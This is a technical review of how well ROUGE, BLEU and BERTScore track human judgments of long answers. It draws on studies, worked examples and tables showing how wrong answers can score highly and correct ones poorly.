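LiveQA's answers came from systems built in 2017, before chatbots based on large language models, so they probably varied more in quality than current answers do. Earlier research on other tasks found that automatic scores are better at identifying poor texts than at ranking good ones. Oliva and colleagues cite a related finding that different versions of ROUGE disagreed more with each other on highly rated summaries.

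BERTScore may also do better on short answers. In Chinese, it reached 0.42 on skin conditions and 0.39 on conversations between doctors and patients, where the best LLM judge reached only 0.31. Yim and colleagues attribute this to shorter responses. The Chinese ratings also measured whether an answer was consistent with the references, which is closer than overall quality to what BERTScore measures. But short answers can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore did best on LiveQA, where one reference, on removing ear wax, is well over 100 words long. It also reached only 0.12 on wounds in Chinese.

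The choice of ROUGE version mattered more in Chinese than in English. For skin conditions, ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.41, while ROUGE-1 had 0.18 and ROUGE-L 0.12. Oliva and colleagues found that the ranking of the versions also varied in earlier research. ROUGE-1 was the weakest version in one study of news summaries and the best in another with different data, and ROUGE-3 was among the best for summaries of scientific articles. A researcher who picks the version after seeing the results can therefore make ROUGE look much better than it would if the version were chosen in advance.

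#### Scoring the doctors' own answers

Yim and colleagues also took one doctor's answer about each wound, treated it as a candidate and scored it against the answers of two other doctors. They scored GPT-4o's answers against all three doctors. For the English answers, the averages were:

| Measure | Doctors' answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
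| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 |

The experts accepted 97.5% of other doctors' answers and rated GPT-4o's lower on average, but all three automatic scores were at least as high for GPT-4o. The disagreement was larger in Chinese, where the experts' scores were 0.975 for doctors and 0.661 for GPT-4o, while the ROUGE-L scores were 0.225 for doctors and 0.496 for GPT-4o.

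This comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because an extra reference gives an answer another chance to match. The two human figures also measure slightly different things, since the doctors' figure is the share of their answers that colleagues found acceptable, while GPT-4o's is an average rating. Still, the source that experts liked less had the higher ROUGE-L score.

More references don't always make grading more accurate, even for an LLM judge. When GPT-4o judged answers about wounds, its average correlation with human ratings (across three coefficients) rose from 0.24 without a reference to 0.32 with one and 0.38 with three. For skin conditions, it rose from 0.18 without a reference to 0.42 with one, then fell to 0.38 with three. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin references varied too much because some questions had several different answers.

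### Single answers and averages over whole models

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlations. It tested models on local knowledge about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, using questions and reference answers that native speakers wrote from Wikipedia. Most references are short noun phrases of about 20 to 35 characters, such as the name of a singer or a cave, so the results are little evidence about long answers. They do show how much the level of analysis matters.

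For text questions, Libovický and colleagues compared five models in each of six combinations of country and language. The system-level Pearson correlations with human ratings of correctness averaged 0.92 for ROUGE-L, 0.88 for BLEU and 0.86 for BERTScore. They attribute the good results to the many names in the answers, since a name is usually either right or wrong and has few synonyms. With Spearman's coefficient, BERTScore did better than BLEU: the averages were 0.83 for ROUGE-L, 0.73 for BLEU and 0.82 for BERTScore. For questions about pictures, BERTScore's Spearman correlation fell to −0.27, while ROUGE-L's was 0.76.

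With only five models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers Spearman's coefficient to 0.9. The models were also fairly easy to rank, since the best answered 59% of the Czech text questions correctly when asked in Czech and the worst answered 23%.

Part of the data also appears to contain a copying error. The published automatic scores for text questions about Ukraine are identical to those for Czechia, and the Ukrainian correlations seem to use the copied scores. Excluding Ukraine makes little difference to the conclusion. ROUGE-L's average Spearman correlation stays at about 0.83, and BERTScore's falls from 0.82 to 0.80.

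For individual answers to the text questions, ROUGE-L's correlation with correctness was only 0.48, even though the references were short and factual, compared with 0.79 for an LLM judge. ROUGE-L's correlation varied by language, from 0.66 for Czech to 0.15 for Ukrainian. The Ukrainian result may be low because some ROUGE programs discard letters outside the basic Latin alphabet. On picture questions in Ukrainian, no model's average ROUGE-L score was above 0.026, although people accepted up to 30% of a model's answers.

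#### Why averaging raises the correlation

A simple model of the scores explains how 0.48 and 0.92 can come from the same answers. Suppose that a score varies partly because answers differ in quality and partly for unrelated reasons, such as the choice of synonyms. If s is the standard deviation due to quality and n is the standard deviation due to everything else, then Pearson's correlation between score and quality is:

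r = s / √(s² + n²)

With s = 0.05 and n = 0.10, the correlation over single answers is 0.45. Averaging the scores of 100 answers from each model reduces the unrelated variation to a tenth, or 0.01. Models usually differ less in average quality than single answers do. If s falls by half as a result, to 0.025, the system-level correlation is 0.93.

The formula also shows that if all the models are about equally good, s is small and even a system-level correlation can be low. Averaging cancels only random differences. If one model always writes longer answers and the score penalises length, that penalty remains however many answers a researcher averages. So a high system-level correlation for short names is weak evidence that ROUGE-L can rank chatbots by their long answers.

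### The studies side by side

The coefficients below are Spearman's, except for single answers in *CUS-QA*, where the human rating is either "correct" or "incorrect" and the coefficient is a form of Pearson's. The counts for *MORQA* include all the rated answers in each dataset, and the *CUS-QA* count is an estimate based on the numbers of questions, models and languages. The last column gives the result for the best LLM judge in each study, so it slightly overstates how well LLM judges perform.

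| Study | Task | Rated answers | Level | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Factual questions (WikiEval) | 350 | Answers | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Xian and colleagues | Ambiguous factual questions (ASQA) | 343 | Answers | 0.11 | – | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Xian and colleagues | Open-ended questions (ANTIQUE) | 1,386 | Answers | −0.08 | – | −0.24 | 0.85 |
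| Yim and colleagues | General health, English | 233 | Answers | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Yim and colleagues | Skin conditions, English | 458 | Answers | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Yim and colleagues | Wounds, English | 594 | Answers | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Yim and colleagues | Doctor–patient conversations, Chinese | 1,485 | Answers | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Asano and colleagues | Movements over a day, faithfulness | – | Answers | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
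| Asano and colleagues | Movements over a week, faithfulness | – | Answers | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Libovický and colleagues | Local facts, short references | About 14,000 | Answers | 0.48 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Libovický and colleagues | Local facts, short references | About 14,000 | Five models per setting | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

For single answers, ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgements exceeded 0.25 only on WikiEval and *CUS-QA*, the two datasets where a question usually has one factual answer. BERTScore was more useful on medical questions but had the lowest correlation in the table on ANTIQUE, so it isn't a safe replacement for ROUGE-L on open questions.

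Even the highest correlation for either score on long answers, 0.56, leaves a lot of room for error. If scores and ratings followed a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.56 would mean that the answer with the higher score also had the higher human rating in about 70% of pairs. At 0.11, the figure would be about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

All these answers came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models write more fluently and make fewer factual mistakes, so their answers may differ less in quality, which would lower the correlations further. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 7,649 comparisons between pairs of long answers, with references, for 1,625 questions on 15 topics.

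## How does a wrong or unhelpful answer earn a high score?

ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore give every token about the same weight, but a single token can decide whether an answer is true. A wrong answer can score almost as high as a copy of the reference if the mistake takes up only a word or two. An unhelpful answer can gain points by repeating words from the question, or just by being long enough.

### What one wrong word costs

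Suppose a candidate answer copies a reference of n words but changes one word. The other n − 1 words still match, so precision and recall are both (n − 1)/n, and the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are too. For a 100-word reference, both scores are 0.99, whether the changed word is "the" or the name of a drug.

BLEU-4 takes off more, because the wrong word also breaks every run of words that contains it: two runs of two words, three of three and four of four. The precisions become:

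- p1 = (n − 1)/n
- p2 = (n − 3)/(n − 1)
- p3 = (n − 5)/(n − 2)
- p4 = (n − 7)/(n − 3)

BERTScore can take off even less than ROUGE, because it usually pairs the wrong word with the one it replaced, and two numbers or two city names tend to have similar embeddings. If their cosine is s and every other token keeps a perfect match, the score is:

BERTScore F1 = 1 − (1 − s)/n

The last column of this table assumes s = 0.85, the invented cosine for "rises" and "falls" in the earlier worked example:

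| Words in the reference | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.858 | 0.9925 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.9985 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.9995 |

The real loss in BERTScore is probably a little larger, because changing a word also shifts the embeddings of its neighbours. BERTScore's narrow range exaggerates the contrast with ROUGE. After rescaling with a baseline of 0.83, a loss of 0.0015 becomes 0.009, about the same as the loss in ROUGE-1. If the cosine were 0.95, the rescaled loss would be only 0.003.

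An answer that copies a 100-word reference answer but replaces five words with false ones still scores 0.95 on ROUGE-1, while a correct answer of the same length that replaces 30 words with synonyms scores 0.70.

Most chatbot answers aren't near-copies of a reference, but overlap scores don't penalize errors in them any more heavily. If only 40 of an answer's 100 words match the reference, a false statement among the other 60 lowers the score exactly as much as a true one of the same length.

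### Five kinds of error

This invented reference has 17 words: "the library closed in 2019 because the roof leaked but mayor lopez did not order the repairs". Each of the first five candidates contains one kind of error, and the last is a correct paraphrase:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "not": "... mayor lopez did order the repairs" | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.832 |
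| Changed number: "... closed in 2009 ..." | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.828 |
| Swapped name: "... mayor garcia ..." | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.828 |
| Reversed cause and effect: "the roof leaked because the library closed in 2019 but ..." | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| Invented detail: "... did not order the repairs and later resigned" | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.837 |
| Correct paraphrase: "a leaking roof shut the library in 2019 and mayor lopez never had it fixed" | 0.438 | 0.375 | 0 |

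All five wrong answers score well above the correct one on every score.

A wrong number lowers a ROUGE or BLEU score by the same amount however far off it is. If the correct year is 2019, "2018", "2009" and "1019" are all penalized equally, and a tenfold overdose lowers the score no more than a rounding error. BERTScore could in principle do better, but *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT represents numbers imprecisely, handles names unreliably and is often insensitive to negation.

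When an answer swaps cause and effect, ROUGE-1 stays at 1, and BLEU-4 drops noticeably only if the clauses are short. Machine Translate's *Evaluation metric using BERT sentence representations* notes that BLEU penalises the swap only mildly when the clauses are long. For example, if "A because B" becomes "B because A" and each clause has 50 words, only the multi-word sequences that contain "because" stop matching, and BLEU-4 is 0.977. ROUGE-L is the most sensitive to this error, falling to 0.495 if the two clauses share no words.

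The invented resignation costs no more than a true addition of three words would, and it doesn't lower recall at all.

### Do the scores fall when researchers insert errors?

In tests with real texts, the scores usually fall when a text gets worse, but a harmless change of wording often lowers them more.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged good human translations and summaries in various ways. A metric passed a test if its score fell as the damage increased. BERTScore passed the tests with inserted negations and switched names. However, a metric could pass even if its score fell very slightly, and the tests compared each text only with damaged versions of itself. In practice, developers compare answers that also differ in wording.

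He and colleagues also had a program search for edits that BERTScore would miss. Some even raised the score, such as changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers", which increased it by 0.28%. Because these cases came from a deliberate search, and BERTScore didn't consistently miss similar edits applied across the whole dataset, they don't show how often this happens.

#### Similar wording can outweigh correctness

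Hanna and Bojar tested what happens when correctness and wording conflict. They used German-to-English machine translations that contained errors, each paired with a corrected version and a separate human translation.

In the easy test, the human translation was the reference, and BERTScore had to prefer the corrected machine translation to the uncorrected one. In the hard test, the corrected machine translation was the reference, so the uncorrected one had nearly the same wording. BERTScore then had to prefer the human translation, which was correct but worded differently. These are the percentages of cases it got right:

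| Error in the machine translation | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word choice | 98.2 | 46.2 |
| Missing word | 97.0 | 46.3 |
| Wrong word order | 97.0 | 44.4 |
| Wrong inflection | 100 | 50.0 |
| Untranslated word | 100 | 72.7 |

BERTScore almost always scored the wrong translation lower when neither candidate had an advantage in wording. When the wrong translation had that advantage, BERTScore was mostly no better than chance. It improved when the wrong translation contained more errors, which fits the arithmetic above.

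BLEU was right less than half the time in the easy test and less than 13% of the time in the hard one. Ties may explain part of this, since Hanna and Bojar gave credit only for a strictly higher score, and BLEU often gives two single sentences a score of 0.

#### A test on spine reports

A more recent test used reports on scans of the lower back. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, altered reference reports in ways that either kept or changed the diagnosis, and measured how far the scores fell. For BERTScore, the results were:

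| Change to the report | Intended effect on the diagnosis | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes, such as a standard header or repeated sentences | None | 11.5% |
| Synonyms | None | 6.6% |
| Added or removed negations | Reversed | 6.6% |
| Exchanged medical terms | Changed | 5.5% |
| Wrong level of the spine | Changed | 5.3% |

Reversing a diagnosis lowered scores no more than rephrasing it, and pointing a surgeon to the wrong disc lowered them less than adding a header and repeating sentences. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the changes didn't all affect the same number of words. The distinction between harmless and harmful changes is also unclear in places. Palau and colleagues treat swapping "stenosis" and "narrowing" as changing the diagnosis, although stenosis means narrowing. They also list "disc bulge" and "disc protrusion" as harmless synonyms, but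 radiologists distinguish them. The results for negations and spinal levels don't have this problem.

#### Errors in the reference

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) left the machine translations unchanged and put errors into the references. They used 705 passages each for translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Flipping a negation in the reference lowered BERTScore by only 0.011 on average. Scrambling or deleting characters in part of the reference lowered it by 0.094, but also changed far more of the text.

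Their most striking result is weak evidence about how swapped names affect scores. When they replaced names in the references with other names, BERTScore rose in 95% of cases, by 0.037 on average, and chrF, a score that counts shared runs of characters, rose by 43 points out of 100. But a wrong name shouldn't make a reference more similar to a translation that has the right one. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered references and may have changed more than the names.

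Kim and colleagues also point out that a wrong answer can score well simply because the reference itself may be wrong. They looked at professional evaluations of translations from the 2022 to 2024 WMT contests, in which annotators had marked at least one error in 19 to 87% of the human reference passages, depending on the language pair. Many of these errors were minor, but a candidate translation still gets full marks for repeating one and loses points for avoiding it.

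### Botanical answers, insurance clauses and spine scans

Inserting errors into answers tests how sensitive a score is to those errors, but not how often real systems score well despite making them. Studies of real systems' output are less conclusive than their headlines suggest.

Nainia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to answer questions in French about plant descriptions, such as what shape the base of a leaf has. They picked 100 answers at random, and a biodiversity expert rated each from 1 to 5 on five qualities. These are the Pearson correlations with three of them:

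| Score | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | – | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

For fluency, no correlation was above 0.20, and for the correct use of botanical terms, none was above about 0.11.

The average ROUGE-L was 77 out of 100, so these answers were close to their references, and a single wrong word could easily have had little effect on the score. But few answers were wrong. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, and with so little variation in the ratings, even a good metric would have been unlikely to correlate strongly with them.

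Nainia and colleagues write that high-scoring answers can contain critical errors, but none of their three worked examples is a clear case. Two are accurate answers with lower scores. The third, with a BERTScore of 0.96, lists the organs mentioned in a plant description but leaves out the peduncle, the stalk that carries the flowers. The expert still gave it 5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness. The study is stronger evidence that the scores can't rank mostly good answers by quality than that bad answers get high scores.

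#### The figure of 82%

In law, swapping a word for a near-synonym can be an error. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which mean much the same in everyday speech. In Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. A score that gives credit for similar words will tend to give credit to an answer that confuses the two.

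Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. The researchers also scored each simplification with BERTScore, using the original clause as the reference. On the test set of about 90 pairs, BERTScore was higher than the students' average rating in 82.22% of cases.

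That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the researchers matched the two scales. They only multiplied BERTScore by 10, so 0.9 became 9 out of 10. Unrelated English sentences already score about 0.8 with the default model, so a BERTScore on its usual scale would exceed almost any human rating below 8, however good or bad the simplification was. The researchers' own check fits this explanation. When they paired unrelated sentences from two Quebec laws, no pair scored near zero.

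BERTScore's correlation with the ratings, which doesn't depend on how the two scales are aligned, was 0.46, the highest of the seven existing metrics in the study. But the law students agreed only weakly with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and BERTScore used a model trained on English to compare French sentences. So the study supports the view that BERTScore is a mediocre guide to legal meaning, but it doesn't establish that it overrates four in five simplifications.

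#### Clear lungs on a spine scan

Palau and colleagues report a more obvious failure. When they gave a scan of the lower back to MAIRA-2, a model designed for chest X-rays, its report began by describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. It then described a severe fracture of a vertebra, while the radiologist's report mentioned only bulging discs. MAIRA-2's reports for the same dataset had an average BERTScore of 89.7 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for the best model. These averages don't show what this particular report scored, but a developer who saw only a 1.9-point difference would be unlikely to realize that a model was describing the wrong part of the body.

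The best models weren't reliable either. In a separate task, the researchers asked models which discs showed a given problem. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on affected and healthy discs, was between 50 and 57%, and guessing would get 50%. ChatGPT-5.0 and the larger version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, were close to chance even though their written reports had BERTScores above 91.

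### Unhelpful answers

An answer can be useless without being false. In the ibuprofen example, Answer D only tells the patient to ask someone else, but it came second on all three scores. Repeating the question can also earn a high score. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin" has six words, four of which appear in the reference in the same order. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L F1 are both 8/20, or 0.40, higher than the scores of both correct answers (0.378 and 0.154).

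Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that this also works on a real benchmark. They used ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and entered deliberately useless answers alongside real systems. RAG and BART + DPR were systems that looked up documents before answering. The table gives ROUGE-L out of 100:

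| Answer | Validation questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| A random answer to another question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 | – |

Repeating the question as the answer scored higher than RAG on both sets and higher than BART + DPR on one. A random answer to a different question also scored slightly higher than RAG. For one question about shielding electronics, a random answer about fast and slow lanes on the internet scored 19.4, while a human answer to the actual question scored 18.6.

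The new system also scored higher than the longest human answer, but when people compared the two directly, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% preferred the system's. People on Reddit can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, which put the human answers at a disadvantage on ROUGE-L and may explain part of the gap in scores.

#### Why padding can pay

The formula for ROUGE-1 F1 also shows when extra words pay. If someone adds k words to the candidate and j of them produce new matches, the score rises whenever:

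j/k > F1/2

Adding text raises a low score more easily than a high one. At an F1 of 0.20, which is typical of ELI5, the score rises if one in every nine added words is a new match with the reference. Common words such as "the" and "of" can supply many of those matches, until the candidate contains them as many times as the reference does.

The same rule applies to ROUGE-L if j is the increase in the longest common subsequence. Copying the question several times can therefore raise the score, because a second copy can match later words in the reference that the first copy couldn't match without losing some of its other matches.

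Cutting a passage from an answer also raises its F1 if the share of the passage's words that match the reference is below half the answer's current F1. For example, suppose the reference and the answer are 100 words each, with 50 matches in the answer's first 60 words and 10 in its last 40. The complete answer has an F1 of 0.60. Cutting the last 40 words raises the score to 100/160, or 0.625, although the answer now stops in the middle.

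He et al. found that cutting words from the end of real summaries didn't reliably lower BERTScore F1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. For BERTScore, precision rose enough to cancel out the loss of recall. They suggest that different summaries of the same article resemble each other most at the beginning. Long answers may follow a similar pattern if they open with the obvious points and leave warnings and exceptions until the end. The scores did fall when words were cut from single translated sentences, where the candidate and reference were nearly identical and every missing word reduced the overlap.

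#### What has changed since 2021?

ROUGE-L still uses the same formula as when Krishna and colleagues ran their tests, so copied questions and padding can still earn points. The systems they tested are obsolete, and today's chatbots would answer the same questions much better. BERTScore has a similar weakness. In Krishnappa and colleagues' 2026 tests on Reddit questions, it barely separated answers to the right question from answers to the wrong one.

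Overlap scores are hard to inflate with self-praise because they only count matching words. He and colleagues submitted a "summary" that only praised itself as coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval, which uses a language model to judge whether a summary is good, gave it 0.905, compared with 0.864 for real summaries. ROUGE-L gave it 0.126, compared with 0.286 for the real ones.

### Do the errors cancel out in averages?

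Averaging a model's scores over many answers cancels out chance differences in wording, but it doesn't increase the penalty for each error.

Suppose model X has one false word in 30% of its answers and model Y in 10%, and all answers are otherwise near-copies of 100-word references. Each false word lowers an answer's ROUGE-1 by 0.01, so the models' average scores differ by 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, a developer would need about 20,000 independent answers from each model for this difference to be twice its standard error. Giving both models the same questions could reduce that number. But if model X also used one more of the reference's words per answer than Y, it would gain 0.01 on average and score higher than Y, and collecting more answers would not correct this.

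Scoring errors cancel most reliably when they affect all the systems equally. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems using their damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, including flipped negations, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed places. But every system was scored against the same damaged references, so this doesn't show what happens when one system makes more errors than another. With swapped names, BERTScore reversed the order of 5 to 7 pairs, though the doubts about those references apply here too.

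Averages are also more trustworthy when bad answers are bad throughout. If a weak model often writes about the wrong person or event, many of its words won't match. Beauchemin and colleagues' data show how much easier large differences are to detect. When they added identical and unrelated sentence pairs to their legal test, BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94. BERTScore was no better at judging the simplifications, but it could easily tell a copy from an unrelated sentence.

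BERTScore is better than the overlap scores at detecting these errors, both on PAWS, the collection of scrambled sentences, and in Hanna and Bojar's tests. This helps most when the candidates' wording is about equally close to the reference, as in the easy test, where BERTScore recognised at least 97% of the corrected translations. Answers from two versions of the same model may come close to this. Answers from different companies' models usually differ in length and style, so a developer comparing them can't assume that the model with the higher BERTScore makes fewer mistakes.

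## Why do correct and helpful answers get low scores?

A correct answer can score badly because it is much longer than the reference, because it uses different words, or because the reference is a poor standard. These causes often occur together. A chatbot that explains its answer writes more than a terse reference does, uses its own wording, and may make good points that the reference leaves out.

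### The length ceiling

ROUGE-1 F1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the two texts. A reference of r words can supply at most r matches, so for a candidate of c words, where c is at least r:

ROUGE-1 F1 ≤ 2r / (c + r)

A candidate reaches this ceiling only if it contains every word of the reference. Answer C in the ibuprofen example does, so its score of 0.378 is the highest that any 60-word answer could get. ROUGE-L has the same ceiling. BLEU-4 has a lower one for long answers, because extra words reduce all four of its precisions. For a 100-word reference, the highest possible scores are:

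| Words in the answer | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

An answer four times as long as the reference gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of at most 0.4, however good it is. If the reference has 100 words, a 100-word answer that shares 41 of them scores higher. An answer a quarter as long as the reference also scores at most 0.4.

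BERTScore has no such strict ceiling, because every extra token gets some credit for its best match in the reference. Suppose a candidate contains the whole reference with perfect matches, but three quarters of its tokens are extra. If those extra tokens match only as well as unrelated text does (about 0.83), precision is 0.87 and F1 is 0.93. After rescaling, F1 is 0.60, so the extra length still lowers the score a lot.

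The maximum possible score is lowest when references are very short. One question in the medical data of Yim and colleagues asks for a diagnosis of a skin problem, and a reference answer in English is "Consider Plantar wart." A 60-word answer that names the wart and explains how to treat it could get a ROUGE-1 F1 of at most 6/63, or 0.095.

A similar mismatch appears in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), which used the news dataset XL-Sum, where the reference summaries are notably shorter than the models' summaries. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which tended to write shorter summaries than the other models, came closest to the references on ROUGE. When the researchers compared all the summaries with the full articles instead, the reference summaries had by far the lowest ROUGE scores, as expected from the ceiling on scores when a short text is compared with a long one.

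#### Scores fall as answers get longer

Xian and colleagues sorted the answers in each of their three datasets into five equal-sized groups by length. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as answers got longer. They suggest that longer answers may contain redundant or irrelevant material, but the ceiling on ROUGE-L scores could produce this pattern for ROUGE-L even if every extra word were useful.

On ANTIQUE, the dataset of open-ended questions, human ratings seem to have risen with length, so the two scores moved in the opposite direction from human judgment. LLM judges' ratings rose more than people's did. The groups mix answers from different models, so some of these trends may reflect other differences between models that write long answers and models that write short ones, rather than length itself.

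### A terse model at the top of an Arabic leaderboard

The penalty for length can change which model seems best. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on Arabic tasks ranging from question answering to creative writing. It first scored translations with BLEU and everything else with summary-level ROUGE-L. SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, scored highest, ahead of much larger models.

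The researchers were surprised and looked at samples of the output. SILMA-9B usually gave just the answer, while the other models added explanations. For one question, the reference answer was "Paris", and SILMA-9B gave only that word. Another model also answered Paris, then described the route of a torch relay through the city. Translated into English, that answer has 38 words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 would be 2/39, or about 0.05, compared with 1 for SILMA-9B.

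Three people then rated every model's answers to 254 questions from 0 to 3, and the researchers later had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the whole test set on the same scale:

| Model | ROUGE-L and BLEU | Human rating | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILMA-9B | 0.31 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 2.58 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.16 | 2.44 | 1.99 |

SILMA-9B fell to 18th place with the human raters and 17th with the judge. Length probably explains only part of the automatic scores. Another model, Nuha v2, tied with SILMA-9B at 0.31, and human raters scored it fairly highly, at 2.42.

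### How much does different wording cost?

A simple model shows how quickly a correct paraphrase loses points. Suppose that it has the same length and word order as the reference, but each word has only a probability q of being the same. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are then about q. A run of n words survives only if all n words do, which has a probability of qⁿ, so BLEU-4 is about:

(q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = q^2.5

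BLEU-4 is about 0.77 when 90% of the words stay the same, 0.41 at 70%, and 0.18 at 50%. Real paraphrases also change word order, which lowers BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L further.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had linguists reword German reference translations as much as possible without changing their meaning. They then scored the same translations from Facebook's system, which human raters had ranked best in a translation contest, against both sets of references. The BLEU score was 43.6 out of 100 with the original references and 15.1 with the reworded ones.

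#### Languages with many word forms

Exact matching lowers scores more in languages where words take many forms, because a word counts as a match only if it has the same form as in the reference. If 70% of the words agree but only 80% of those have the same form, the share of words that match (q) falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and BLEU-4 falls from 0.41 to 0.23.

Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so ROUGE and BLEU count "kitab" (book) and "alkitab" (the book) as different words. Al-Matham and colleagues give this as one reason both metrics did poorly in their tests. Mondshine and colleagues found that splitting words into smaller pieces solves only part of the problem.

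#### How far does BERTScore solve the problem?

In these studies, BERTScore agreed with human ratings only modestly better than BLEU or ROUGE-L, although it should be fairer to paraphrases. In Freitag and colleagues' main test of 22 systems, BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for BLEU. In the Arabic tests, the average correlations were 0.18 for BERTScore, 0.13 for BLEU and 0.11 for ROUGE-L. The models' long explanations lowered BERTScore's precision too, and its partial credit for synonyms doesn't correct that.

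### When the reference is the problem

An accurate reference can still favour worse answers. Human translators often stay close to the word order and phrasing of the original, a style known as *translationese*. A system that translates into German in this style matches more of the reference's wording than one that writes natural German.

Freitag and colleagues compared three versions of a translation system. People gave the plainest version the lowest rating and the two that produced more natural German higher ones:

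| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, original references | BLEU, reworded references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on translated text only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra German training text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The worst system scored highest against the original references. Scoring against the reworded references put the systems in the right order, although the differences are small. Across the 22 contest systems, rewording the references raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79, about as much as switching to BERTScore did. On the previous year's data, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

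The matching phrases suggest why. With the original references, the most common four-token match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With the reworded references, the most common matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

A follow-up experiment, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), used reworded references to choose a translation system's settings. The resulting system scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on the standard references than one tuned in the usual way, but people rated it higher on average (4.72 against 4.27).

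#### Poor references in news summarisation

These translation experiments are old, as are the first studies that found the same problem with language models. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO, which was trained to imitate the reference summaries of news datasets, and T0, which was trained on many tasks. People chose GPT-3's summary as the best 58% of the time for 100 recent CNN articles and 57% of the time for 100 recent BBC articles. They chose BRIO's and T0's summaries no more than 36% of the time each.

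On the standard test sets, however, GPT-3 scored lower than BRIO:

| Test set | ROUGE-L, GPT-3 | ROUGE-L, BRIO | BERTScore, GPT-3 | BERTScore, BRIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 24.7 | 31.4 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| XSum (BBC) | 20.6 | 41.0 | 0.869 | 0.901 |

Researchers had previously considered a difference of about five ROUGE points large enough to trust. The human ratings and automatic scores came from different articles, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Length also explains little of it, because GPT-3's BBC summaries averaged 28 words and XSum's references 23, which would still allow a ROUGE-L of about 91.

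Imitating the references seems to affect scores more than being correct and helpful does. T0 was trained on three of the four datasets used in the test, and it scored higher than GPT-3 on those three but lower on the fourth.

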